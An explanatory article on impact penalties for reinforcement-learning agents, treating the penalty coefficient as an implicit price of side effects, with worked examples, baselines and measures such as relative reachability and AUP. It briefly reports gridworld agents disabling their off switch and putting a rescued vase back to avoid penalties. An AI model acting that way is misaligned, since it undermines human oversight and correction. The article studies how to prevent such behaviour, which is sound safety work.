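# The Weight on an Impact Penalty as an Implicit Price of Side Effects

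## What is an impact penalty, and what does its coefficient do?

An impact penalty is an amount that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's reward, in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, to maximize a numerical reward. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing needless damage while it does its job, including damage that nobody thought to forbid. The penalty coefficient sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward for doing the job.

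A robot that carries boxes across a living room is an example of an *agent*. At each moment the room is in some *state* (where the robot stands, where the boxes are, whether the vase on the floor is whole), and the robot takes an *action*, such as one step to the left. A *policy* determines which action the agent takes in each state. The *reward function* gives a number for each state and action, and training moves the policy towards collecting the most reward over time. The *task reward* is the part of the reward that the designer writes to get the job done. Here it gives points for each delivered box and deducts a small amount for every step.

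If the vase stands on the robot's shortest path and the task reward does not depend on it, the robot can save a few steps by walking through the vase and lose no reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the problem with this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and expected that a robot rewarded only for moving the box would probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, used the same example on the podcast AXRP, explaining that breaking the vase is unnecessary because the agent could go around it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, because the task requires it.

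### Why a general penalty

Taking points off for broken vases protects only the vases. As Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to foresee and penalize every such disruption. The agent gives no weight to anything the reward function leaves out, so it will accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain on the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe the same problem for much more powerful systems in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient. The designer can add a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then one against making them unhappy, but the list has to grow as the AI's power grows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a suite of small test environments, describes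 such lists as laborious to write and brittle, and calls for a general heuristic against side effects instead.

A general heuristic is possible partly because side effects look alike across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. It also helps that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides an ideal reward into two components, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. The second is very hard to write down, and a penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to it. This argument holds only on average, and the penalty can be as large for a change that everyone would welcome as for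 one that everyone would hate.

### The common form

Nearly all proposals share one structure:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{deviation from the baseline}$$

The *baseline* is the course of events against which the designer measures impact, often what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a single number. That number is multiplied by the coefficient λ, which is zero or positive, and subtracted from the task reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the agent receives this combined reward at every time step.

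This invented example illustrates what λ does. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The straight route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six and leaves it intact. The deviation measure assigns 1 unit of impact to moving the box, and 5 units in total to moving the box and breaking the vase.

| Plan | Task reward | Measured impact | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
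|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan goes through the vase at λ = 0.1 and around it at λ = 1. Only the coefficient differs between the two columns. It sets the exchange rate between task reward and impact, so at λ = 1 the robot will give up at most one point of reward to avoid each unit of impact. At λ = 5 the totals are −19 for the straight route, −1 for the detour and 0 for staying put, so the robot does not deliver the box. Lindner and colleagues note that too small a λ may leave the side effects in place, while too large a λ restricts even the effects that the task needs.

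Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over an outright ban on certain changes because a ban could prevent the agent from doing its task. If an agent making an omelette were forbidden to make its starting state unreachable, it could not break the eggs, however large the reward. With a suitable penalty coefficient, the reward for the omelette outweighs the impact of breaking the eggs, but the few steps saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the impact of breaking it. The formula separates intended effects from side effects only by the size of the reward at stake, without testing whether an effect is necessary, so both the task reward and λ must be of the right magnitude. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein recommended that the task reward have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Without one, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any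 amount of impact.

Authors use different letters for the coefficient. Lindner and colleagues write λ, Krakovna and colleagues write β, and Armstrong and Levinstein write μ. Alexander Turner, who devised one of the two main measures of impact, in some of his work uses the inverse, R = 1/λ, so a larger R means a bolder agent. Below, the coefficient is always λ, and a larger λ means a more cautious agent.

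### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It fails as soon as anything else in the environment moves, because the agent is then penalized for changes it did not cause and can avoid the penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares that the agent crosses one step at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, but agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures took it off the belt.

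An *inaction* baseline removes that incentive by comparing the present state with the one that would exist had the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein defined it as the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. They imagined an activation signal that passes through an unstable gas, so that there is always a tiny chance of the AI staying off. This baseline creates a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. In a second gridworld, a vase rides a belt towards its destruction, and the agent earns reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. With several of the penalties tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

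Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, addressed this problem with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and undoing the rescue later would not reduce the penalty. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, no penalty with this baseline led to offsetting. On its own, though, the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Designers can catch such effects by simulating events forward from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on. Comparing the two futures then reveals the broken vase as a difference between them.

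Stepwise inaction is still used, for example in the side-effect penalty described in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). Its weakness is that it assumes doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any point, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Lindner and colleagues add a case in which people want the agent to offset its effects. An agent opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door, so the penalty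 gives it no reason to do so. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem.

### The deviation measure

If a designer measures impact as the distance between two descriptions of the world, the result depends on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as something that never stops changing. Later work mostly measures what the agent can still do from its current state instead.

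The crudest version penalizes the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed the consequence in a third gridworld, where a box blocks the way to the goal and the agent can only push it. Pushing the box into a corner leaves it stuck for good. Pushing it to the side leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot restore the exact starting position. The measure therefore treated both pushes as equally irreversible, and under all three baselines the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

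**Relative reachability**, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at all states instead of one and takes the average loss:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(\text{reach}(\text{baseline}, x) - \text{reach}(\text{current}, x),\ 0\big)$$

Here *S* is the set of all states, and reach(*s*, *x*) is, in the simplest case, 1 if the agent can get from state *s* to state *x* and 0 otherwise. The living room has four states if we ignore the robot's position: the box is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken. The robot can reach all four from the baseline. After the straight route it can reach only the two with a broken vase, so it has lost two of the four and the measure is 0.5. After the detour it can still reach all four, so the measure is 0. A discounted version gives a state less weight the more steps it takes to reach, so moving the box also raises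 the measure slightly. With two vases in the room there are eight states, and breaking one vase gives a measure of 0.5, while breaking both gives 0.75. The measure grows with the damage but not in proportion to it, and a tenth broken vase would add almost nothing.

**Attainable utility preservation** (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent does not actually pursue. For each one the agent estimates its attainable utility, meaning how well it could do at that goal if it pursued it from now on. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* adds up how far the action shifts these estimates compared with the no-op ∅, the action of doing nothing:

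$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the best total reward available on goal *i* after taking action *a*. (Turner and colleagues also divide this sum by a reference quantity before applying λ.) Turner's earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the idea with paperclips. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do plenty of other things, but an agent that turns the planet into paperclips cannot. The designer may have written the wrong task reward and may not know the right one, but an action that makes many goals much harder to achieve will probably do the same to the right one. Breaking a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves vases. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in their small gridworlds five were enough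 to produce the cautious behaviour. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has one auxiliary goal, which is to reach that state.

AUP also differs in penalizing gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. If an agent is about to be switched off, evading the switch leaves it with more ability than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize the evasion. Krakovna and colleagues tried both variants in a gridworld with an off switch, using the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. The drawback of penalizing any difference is that it can discourage the agent from making improvements that people would want.

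## In what sense is the coefficient an exchange rate?

The box-carrying robot walks through the vase at λ = 0.1 and around it at λ = 1, so its choice must switch at some value in between. That value depends on how much the two plans differ in task reward and in measured impact.

### The acceptance rule

Let A and B be two complete plans for an episode, which is one full run of the task. Write *u* for a plan's total task reward and *I* for its total measured impact. The agent loses λ times the measured impact at every step, so λ factors out of the sum over steps, and the plan's score is *u* − λ*I*. This also holds if the agent discounts later rewards, counting them slightly less, as long as it discounts penalties at the same rate. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, as TurnTrout, 2020) uses these totals, defining a plan's utility as its discounted task reward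 and its impact as its discounted penalty before multiplying by λ.

The agent prefers B to A when B has the higher score:

$$u(B) - \lambda I(B) > u(A) - \lambda I(A)$$

Moving the task rewards to one side and the impacts to the other gives the acceptance rule:

$$u(B) - u(A) > \lambda\,\big[I(B) - I(A)\big]$$

The agent accepts B's extra impact exactly when B's extra task reward exceeds λ times that extra impact. If B has both more reward and more impact, we can divide by the difference in impact. The agent then chooses B whenever λ is below

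$$\frac{u(B) - u(A)}{I(B) - I(A)}$$

This ratio is the break-even rate for the pair. TurnTrout proves the same result in terms of R = 1/λ, so the ratio there is inverted, and the bolder plan scores higher when R is above that inverted ratio.

In the living room, the straight route earns 2 more points than the detour and has 4 more units of impact, so the break-even rate is 0.5. The detour earns 4 more points than staying put and has 1 more unit of impact, so the break-even rate there is 4. The robot therefore breaks the vase at any λ below 0.5, goes around it between 0.5 and 4, and stays put above 4. The coefficient affects the choice between two plans only when the one with more reward also has more impact. Otherwise, the robot prefers the one with more reward at every λ.

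The rule sets no upper limit on impact, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the task reward to be bounded. TurnTrout keeps utilities between 0 and 1, so a plan can beat doing nothing only if its impact is less than 1/λ, because at 1/λ the penalty already equals the maximum reward. The coefficient therefore also sets a cap on impact, and Lindner and colleagues point out that one can read λ more generally as the multiplier attached to a constraint.

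### What the number is a number of

Task reward is measured in points and impact in whatever units the deviation measure uses, so λ must be in points per unit of impact for the penalty to be subtracted from the reward. Lindner and colleagues note that λ in general has to convert units as well as set the strength of the penalty. They make an exception for relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which already measure utility. Even with these measures, the utility belongs to goals other than the task, so the designer still has to decide how many task points a lost point on an auxiliary goal is worth.

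We therefore cannot judge how cautious an agent is from λ alone. Suppose a designer reports relative reachability in percent instead of as a fraction. Breaking the vase now counts as 50 units instead of 0.5, and λ has to fall by a factor of 100 to leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. The same problem arises when comparing published values. Turner and colleagues tested AUP and relative reachability in the same gridworlds, using λ = 0.67 for AUP and λ = 0.2 for relative reachability, the value that matched earlier results. The larger value does not mean that the AUP agent is more cautious, because the two coefficients multiply different measures.

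### Why the comparison is marginal

An agent that accepts a plan whenever its total reward divided by its total impact is above λ can choose wrongly if it has a third option besides the plan and doing nothing. TurnTrout explains why with an example about choosing a job.

You can do one of three jobs: mow a lawn for $20 in one hour, deliver newspapers for $45 in four hours, or tend a garden for $15 in one hour. Dollars stand for task reward, hours stand for impact, and λ is what an hour of your time is worth to you. A job's net value is its pay minus λ times its hours. TurnTrout works this out for an hour worth $11.25, and the table adds a lower and a higher value.

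| Job | Pay | Hours | Net value at $5 an hour | Net value at $11.25 an hour | Net value at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | $20 | 1 | 15 | 8.75 | −5 |
| Deliver newspapers | $45 | 4 | 25 | 0 | −55 |
| Tend the garden | $15 | 1 | 10 | 3.75 | −10 |
| Take no job | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newspapers pay $45 for four hours, an average of $11.25 an hour, but they are the best choice only when an hour is worth less than about $8.33. The relevant comparison is with mowing, and switching from mowing to newspapers adds $25 for three more hours, or $25/3 per extra hour. If an hour is worth $10, for example, newspapers have a net value of $5, which is better than no job, but mowing has a net value of $10. Mowing is best between $8.33 and $20, and taking no job is best above $20. Gardening is never best because mowing pays more for the same time, and some other plans are not best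 at any λ for less obvious reasons.

You can also compare the options by adding the value of your remaining free hours to your earnings. If you have four hours, each worth $11.25, mowing leaves you with $20 and three free hours, worth $53.75 in all. The newspaper job leaves you with $45 and no free hours. Taking no job leaves you with four free hours, also worth $45.

TurnTrout proves that once an agent has taken the trade with the best rate, the remaining trades always have worse rates than they did from the starting point. In the example, newspapers average $11.25 an hour over four hours, but you could have sold the first hour for $20 by mowing. Since that hour pays more than the average, the other three must pay less.

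An agent with an impact penalty may therefore break a vase in one room and spare it in another, even with the same λ. At λ = 1 the robot goes around the vase. If a wall blocks the detour, the robot can only take the straight route, which scores 1, or stay put, which scores 0, so it walks through the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is the same in both rooms, but the wall removes the better alternative. So a designer who sees an agent avoid a side effect can conclude that the agent gave up little enough task reward to make avoiding it worthwhile, but not that it would still avoid the side effect if it had to give up more.

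### Changing the task reward changes the price

Designers often choose the scale of the reward for convenience. This is safe for an agent without a penalty, because multiplying every reward by 10 leaves its optimal policy unchanged, but with a penalty the same multiplication can change the optimal policy. Adding the same constant to every reward at every step is harmless in both cases if all plans run equally long, because the constant cancels when the agent compares them.

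Turner and colleagues prove the exact relation for AUP. If the designer replaces the task reward *R* with *cR* + *b*, where *c* is positive, the designer must also multiply λ by *c* to keep the optimal policy the same. The proof is one line of algebra:

$$cR + b - c\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}} = c\left(R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}\right) + b$$

SCALE is the reference quantity by which Turner and colleagues divide the penalty. The right-hand side is the old penalised reward multiplied by *c* and shifted by *b*, so it ranks policies in the same order. If the designer multiplies the reward by *c* but keeps λ fixed, the agent behaves as if λ had been divided by *c*.

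In Turner and colleagues' experiments, λ was 0.67 by default, and in most of the gridworlds the agent received 1 point for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so it loses all of its attainable utility. After division by SCALE, that loss is exactly 1 unit, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, or 0.33. At any λ above 1 the net reward is negative, and they report that the agent then never reaches the goal.

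Now suppose a designer raises the goal reward to 10, perhaps to help the agent learn faster, and keeps λ at 0.67. The net reward for reaching the goal becomes 9.33, and the agent will reach it at any λ up to 10. The penalty for one unit of scaled impact falls from 67 percent of the goal reward to 6.7 percent, so the designer would have to raise λ to 6.7 to restore the old behaviour. Raising the reward works in the same direction as lowering λ, and when Turner and colleagues lowered λ far enough in the gridworld with the box, the agent began to cause side effects.

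The penalty term has not changed in this example, so a check of the impact measure would find nothing wrong. The same problem arises if a designer reuses a λ that worked for one task on another with larger rewards, because a value of λ is meaningful only for a particular reward function.

### Measured impact and harm

λ sets the amount of task reward per unit of *measured impact*. People who worry about side effects care about a different rate, the amount of task reward for which the agent will do one unit of *harm*. The two are connected through the measure:

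$$\text{reward per unit of harm} = \lambda \times \frac{\text{measured impact}}{\text{harm}}$$

The designer chooses λ directly, but the fraction on the right depends on how the measure responds to each kind of change. If the measure does not respond to a harmful change, the fraction is zero and the harm incurs no penalty at any λ.

Even a measure that registers every harm can penalize equal harms differently. Under relative reachability without discounting, each further broken vase adds half as much impact as the one before. At λ = 4, the penalty is 2 points for the first vase, 1 for the second, and about 0.004 for the tenth. Someone who cares equally about every vase would say the exchange rate falls toward zero as more vases break, though λ stays at 4.

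Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the measure ranks outcomes in the wrong order. An AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a task reward proportional to the production rate. It is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the product, and some release harmless waste such as oxygen while others release toxic waste. A reaction that releases a small mass of poison then scores better than an equally productive one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no value of λ solves the problem, because the plant stands idle at a high λ and may release poison otherwise.

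Raising λ can even make things worse. Suppose that the oxygen reaction is slightly more productive, with these invented numbers:

| Reaction | Task reward | Waste, in tonnes | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases oxygen | 104 | 10 | 100 | 98 |
| Releases poison | 100 | 2 | 99.2 | 98.8 |

The oxygen reaction earns 4 more points than the poison reaction and releases 8 more tonnes of waste, so the break-even rate is 0.5 points per tonne. At λ = 0.4 the system chooses the oxygen reaction. At λ = 0.6, which is supposed to be the more cautious setting, it switches to the poison reaction. The rule worked correctly in both cases, choosing less measured impact when λ was higher, but the mass of waste was a poor measure of harm.

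The mismatch can also arise when a side effect is beneficial. Lindner and colleagues note that if the system found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air without doing its task any worse, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

In the gridworld experiments of Turner and colleagues, the exchange rate in the agent's formula differed from the one in the researchers' grading. The agents received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.67 points per unit of scaled impact. When the researchers graded the trained agents, they also deducted 2 points if the agent had caused the side effect in question, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. The agents never saw this deduction. The grading therefore treated the side effect as twice as bad as the goal was good. The agent's formula penalized it much less, because a single step that only takes abilities away has a scaled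 impact of at most 1 and so loses the agent at most 0.67 points.

The agents still avoided pushing the crate into the corner because the detour was short. With a discount factor of 0.996, each extra step reduced the reward for reaching the goal by only about 0.4 percent, so even a small penalty on the side effect justified going around. Had there been no detour, the two rates would have favoured different behaviour. Staying put would have been better under the grading, since 1 − 2 is negative, but the agent would have gone ahead whenever the scaled impact of the side effect was below roughly 0.5 (leaving aside the small penalties for ordinary movement). Good behaviour in a test where the side effect is easy to avoid is therefore weak evidence that λ matches the value the designer places on avoiding the harm.

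### Why the rate is implicit

The coefficient λ sets an exchange rate between reward and impact even if the designer never thought of it as one. A designer may copy λ from a paper, or try several values and keep one that seems to work, without asking how much damage a delivered box is worth. The agent will still accept every plan whose extra reward exceeds λ times its extra impact and reject the rest.

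A coefficient of zero is also an exchange rate. It is the rate for every agent that has no impact penalty, such as the robot that breaks a vase to save a few steps. At the other extreme, TurnTrout notes that a sufficiently cautious agent will choose a plan with no reward and an impact of 0.99 over a plan with a reward of a billion and an impact of 1. Under the acceptance rule, the agent switches to the first plan when λ exceeds 10<sup>11</sup>. Both extremes are definite views about side effects, though few people would endorse either on reflection.

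Public spending on safety works similarly. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that some federal agencies put an explicit value on a human life when assessing proposed rules, while others avoided doing so. The second group's decisions still implied a value, which anyone could infer from a rule's cost and the number of lives it would save. An agency that adopts a rule costing $50 million to save ten lives treats a life as worth at least $5 million, and one that rejects the rule treats a life as worth no more than that.

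Economists have used this reasoning to estimate the value of a life from decisions. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone reasoned that states that raised the limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. Speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour, fatality rates also rose, and the time saved was worth about $1.54 million per life lost, in 1997 dollars. This figure is an upper bound on the value of a life, because a state that accepted the trade may have been willing to accept a worse one. An agent's choices bound λ in the same way. If the robot walks through the vase although the detour is open, λ is at most 0.5, and if it takes the detour, λ is between 0.5 and 4.

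The inference is less secure for governments than for agents. A legislature may have misjudged how many people a higher limit would kill, so its vote may not show what it thought a life was worth. Governments also do not apply a single rate. Cubi-Molla, Mott and colleagues (2023), in *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, compared the values that departments of the same government use for a year of life in full health. England's Department for Transport was willing to pay up to £70,000, while the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000. An agent that maximizes a penalised reward with a single λ applies the same rate to every unit of measured impact, but it can still weigh equal harms differently if its measure gives them different scores.

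Another difference arises when nobody writes down a number. ABC News (2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits. Officials can weigh deaths that the dollar total leaves out. An agent that maximizes a penalized reward acts only on the total, so if λ is zero and the task reward omits the damage, the damage cannot affect what the agent does.

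## Does the coefficient express a belief about errors in the reward, or a judgement of value?

The last section treated λ as a price, in the way that a speed limit implies a price for a life. Turner and colleagues instead write that, loosely speaking, λ expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the task reward might be misspecified, meaning how far it departs from what the designer wants. A designer who trusts the reward would set λ near zero, and one who suspects that it leaves out something important would set it higher. If λ expressed only these beliefs, designers could choose it by estimating their own errors, without deciding how much a side effect matters.

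### The case for reading λ as a belief

Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent follows a policy that maximizes it, and the designers correct the reward after seeing what went wrong. The agent then starts again with the new version. Over the whole game the agent should have low *regret*, which is the gap between what it could have earned under the correct reward function and what it did earn. In one of their examples, an error in the reward sends a robot assistant to the wrong place in a factory. The designers fix the error and lose little. If the error instead makes the robot break expensive equipment, correcting the reward doesn't repair the equipment, which the correct task may need. So the more errors the designers expect to find, the more task reward it makes sense to give up now to keep the equipment intact.

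Lindner and colleagues add a Bayesian version, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and λ controls how far the result may move away from it. The idea comes from statistics, where it has an exact form. Suppose a statistician fits a line through noisy data by minimizing the squared errors plus λ times the square of the slope. If the noise has variance σ², and the statistician expected a slope near zero, with variance τ², before seeing the data, the best λ is σ²/τ². This λ depends only on beliefs about the noise and the likely slopes, not on anyone's preferences. For an impact penalty, the prior knowledge is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and the written reward is new evidence about what the designer wants.

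The analogy is weakest where the two terms need a common unit. In the statistician's formula, both terms come from logarithms of probabilities, but task reward comes in points. To treat points as evidence, the designer must decide how strongly one point counts in favour of disturbing the world, which amounts to choosing the exchange rate. Lindner and colleagues offer the Bayesian view only as a source of intuition.

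### Side effects as damage to an unknown goal

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the belief reading a firmer basis by defining a negative side effect as a change that reduces how much value the agent can still achieve for the true reward function. That function scores everything the designer cares about, and the agent does not know it. If the true reward depends on vases, breaking one lowers the best total the agent can reach from then on. Pushing a chair aside lowers the total only by the reward lost in pushing it back. If the true reward ignores vases, breaking one is not a negative side effect.

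The definition concerns the agent's abilities, although people are the ones who lose the vase. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Turner, who replied that the two are linked. If people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far the value of the true goal can fall. He added that this assumes the agent's abilities track what people can get, which is not always so. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

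Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, a standalone version of a thesis chapter, turn the definition into a game with a solution. A person knows the true reward function and the agent does not. The agent has only a list of candidates, with a probability for each. At every step there is a fixed chance *q* that the person reveals the true function, after which the agent pursues it as well as possible. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

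$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{q}{1-q}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R(\text{idle}_i) - V_R(s_i)\big]$$

Here *R̄*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the reward for the agent's state at step *i*, averaged over the candidates. *V<sub>R</sub>* is the most reward that the agent could collect from a given state onwards if candidate *R* were the true one, and idle<sub>i</sub> is the state that doing nothing would have led to by step *i*. The bracket is therefore the loss in achievable value, and the symbol 𝔼 averages that loss over the candidates. (The agent must also discount future rewards by an extra factor of 1 − *q* per step.)

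The formula has the shape of an impact penalty, with *q*/(1 − *q*) in place of λ. Turner concludes in the thesis that, under these assumptions, λ is the odds that the agent learns the true reward at a given step. A 10 percent chance gives λ = 0.11, and a 50 percent chance gives λ = 1. He also writes that λ grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so that an agent becomes more cautious the later it expects correction. This is a slip, because the odds fall to zero along with *q*. If the person will never reveal the true goal, the agent has no reason to keep its options open, and the same chapter shows that such an agent can do no better than maximize the average reward. The standalone paper omits the remark.

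This is the best support for the belief reading, because *q*/(1 − *q*) contains a probability and nothing else.

### Why the belief needs a valuation

A short derivation, which none of these authors gives, tests how much of λ can be belief. Suppose a designer thinks that each unit of measured impact damages something that matters with probability *p*, and that the damage would cost *h*, counted in points of task reward. A plan with task reward *u* and impact *I* is then worth *u* − *phI* on average. A risk-neutral designer, who cares only about the average, wants the agent to maximize this quantity. The agent maximizes *u* − λ*I*, so the designer should set

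$$\lambda = p \times h$$

Here are five designers who could be programming the box-carrying robot, whose choice changes at λ = 0.5 and again at λ = 4:

| Probability of damage, *p* | Cost of damage, *h* | λ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Either route scores the same |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Either route scores the same |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Goes around the vase |
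| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Stays put |

Four of the designers believe that a unit of impact does damage one time in ten, yet their choices of λ together produce every behaviour the robot has. Two designers with very different beliefs both choose λ = 0.5, because one expects rare but serious damage and the other expects frequent but minor damage. Neither λ nor the belief is therefore enough to work out the other.

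A defender could point out that Turner and colleagues wrote about the *extent* of the misspecification, not its probability. If we define the extent as *p* × *h*, then λ expresses it exactly. But to estimate the extent, the designer has to know *h*, the number of points of task reward the damaged thing is worth. The designer may treat *h* as a fact to find out, such as how much the vase's owner minds losing it. The designer's estimate is then a belief about somebody's valuation, and it is only as good as that valuation.

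Errors in the task reward also affect λ. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery worth 5, and the reward overstates everything else in the task by the same factor of two. Since λ has to scale with the task reward, the right λ is 2*ph* instead of *ph*. A belief about errors therefore changes the coefficient here, in the direction Turner and colleagues suggest. But the error is a mistake about value, since the designer has to know what a delivery is worth to see that 10 points is too many.

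The derivation also leaves out beneficial changes. If a unit of impact brings an expected benefit *b*, then λ should be *ph* − *b*, which is negative when impact does more good than harm on average. Designers who require λ to be zero or more therefore assume that impact does at least as much harm as good on average.

In the formula with the odds, *h* moves into the list of candidate reward functions, each of which has to specify how many points a broken vase loses compared with a delivered box. If the agent gives a 10 percent probability to a true reward that loses 5 points for the vase, and 90 percent to one that ignores it, the expected loss is 0.5. If it gives 50 percent to a true reward that loses 1 point, the expected loss is also 0.5. The odds need no separate valuation because they multiply a quantity that already contains one. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the list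 of candidates is hard to specify in practice, but they hope that existing penalties produce behaviour that does not depend much on it.

Their experiments partly support this hope. They trained an AUP agent and an ordinary one in two gridworlds from the earlier AUP tests, the one with the crate and one in which the agent can bump into a person. At step 10 they "corrected" both agents by switching them to a true goal that neither had seen. Over 1,000 random true goals, the AUP agent did better 78 percent of the time in the crate world but only 49 percent in the other.

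The researchers also turned the grading from the earlier tests into a true reward, with 1 point for being at the goal square and a deduction of 2 for the side effect. The AUP agent then led by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. When they reversed the sign of that reward, so that the side effect became desirable, the AUP agent trailed by only 2 and 20 points. Caution therefore lost few points even when it was mistaken. But the size of the leads depends on the researchers' choice to deduct 2 points. A loss of 2 points at every step, discounted by 0.996 per step, adds up to 500, close to both leads. If they had deducted 0.2 instead, the leads would have been about a tenth as large.

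The coefficient in these tests was 0.01, which was not taken from the odds formula. An agent that expects correction after ten steps on average has *q* = 0.1 and odds of 0.11. These odds are not directly comparable to the coefficient, because AUP uses a different penalty and the researchers also multiplied the task reward by 0.004 to offset these agents' ability to collect it at every step.

Turner's forecast on AXRP also fits the view that the coefficient expresses a judgement of value better than the view that it expresses a belief about errors in the reward. He imagined a very capable AI system with a knob for how much impact it may have, and expected competing firms to keep turning the knob up. Competition changes how much a firm stands to gain from the system's output, and so how much damage it will risk, but it doesn't make the firm's reward function more accurate.

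### Learning the weight from people

The strongest reply is that designers need to specify only one number, λ, whereas a complete account of human values would have to rank every possible state of the world. They may also be able to learn λ from other people instead of deciding it themselves.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask for feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with a positive task reward. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, learn the whole penalty from feedback. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way, because its model leaves out the rug. A person can approve or reject the robot's actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones. The robot uses this feedback to fit a model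 that predicts the penalty in situations it has not seen, and then plans again.

Even with a learned penalty, they limit how much task reward the robot may give up to reduce side effects, rather than subtracting the penalty from the reward (a later section discusses this approach). The two may have different units, such as the minutes the robot takes and the cost of cleaning a rug, and a weight to combine them would need careful tuning. The penalty also depends on a parameter for how much the user tolerates. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer a little dirt.

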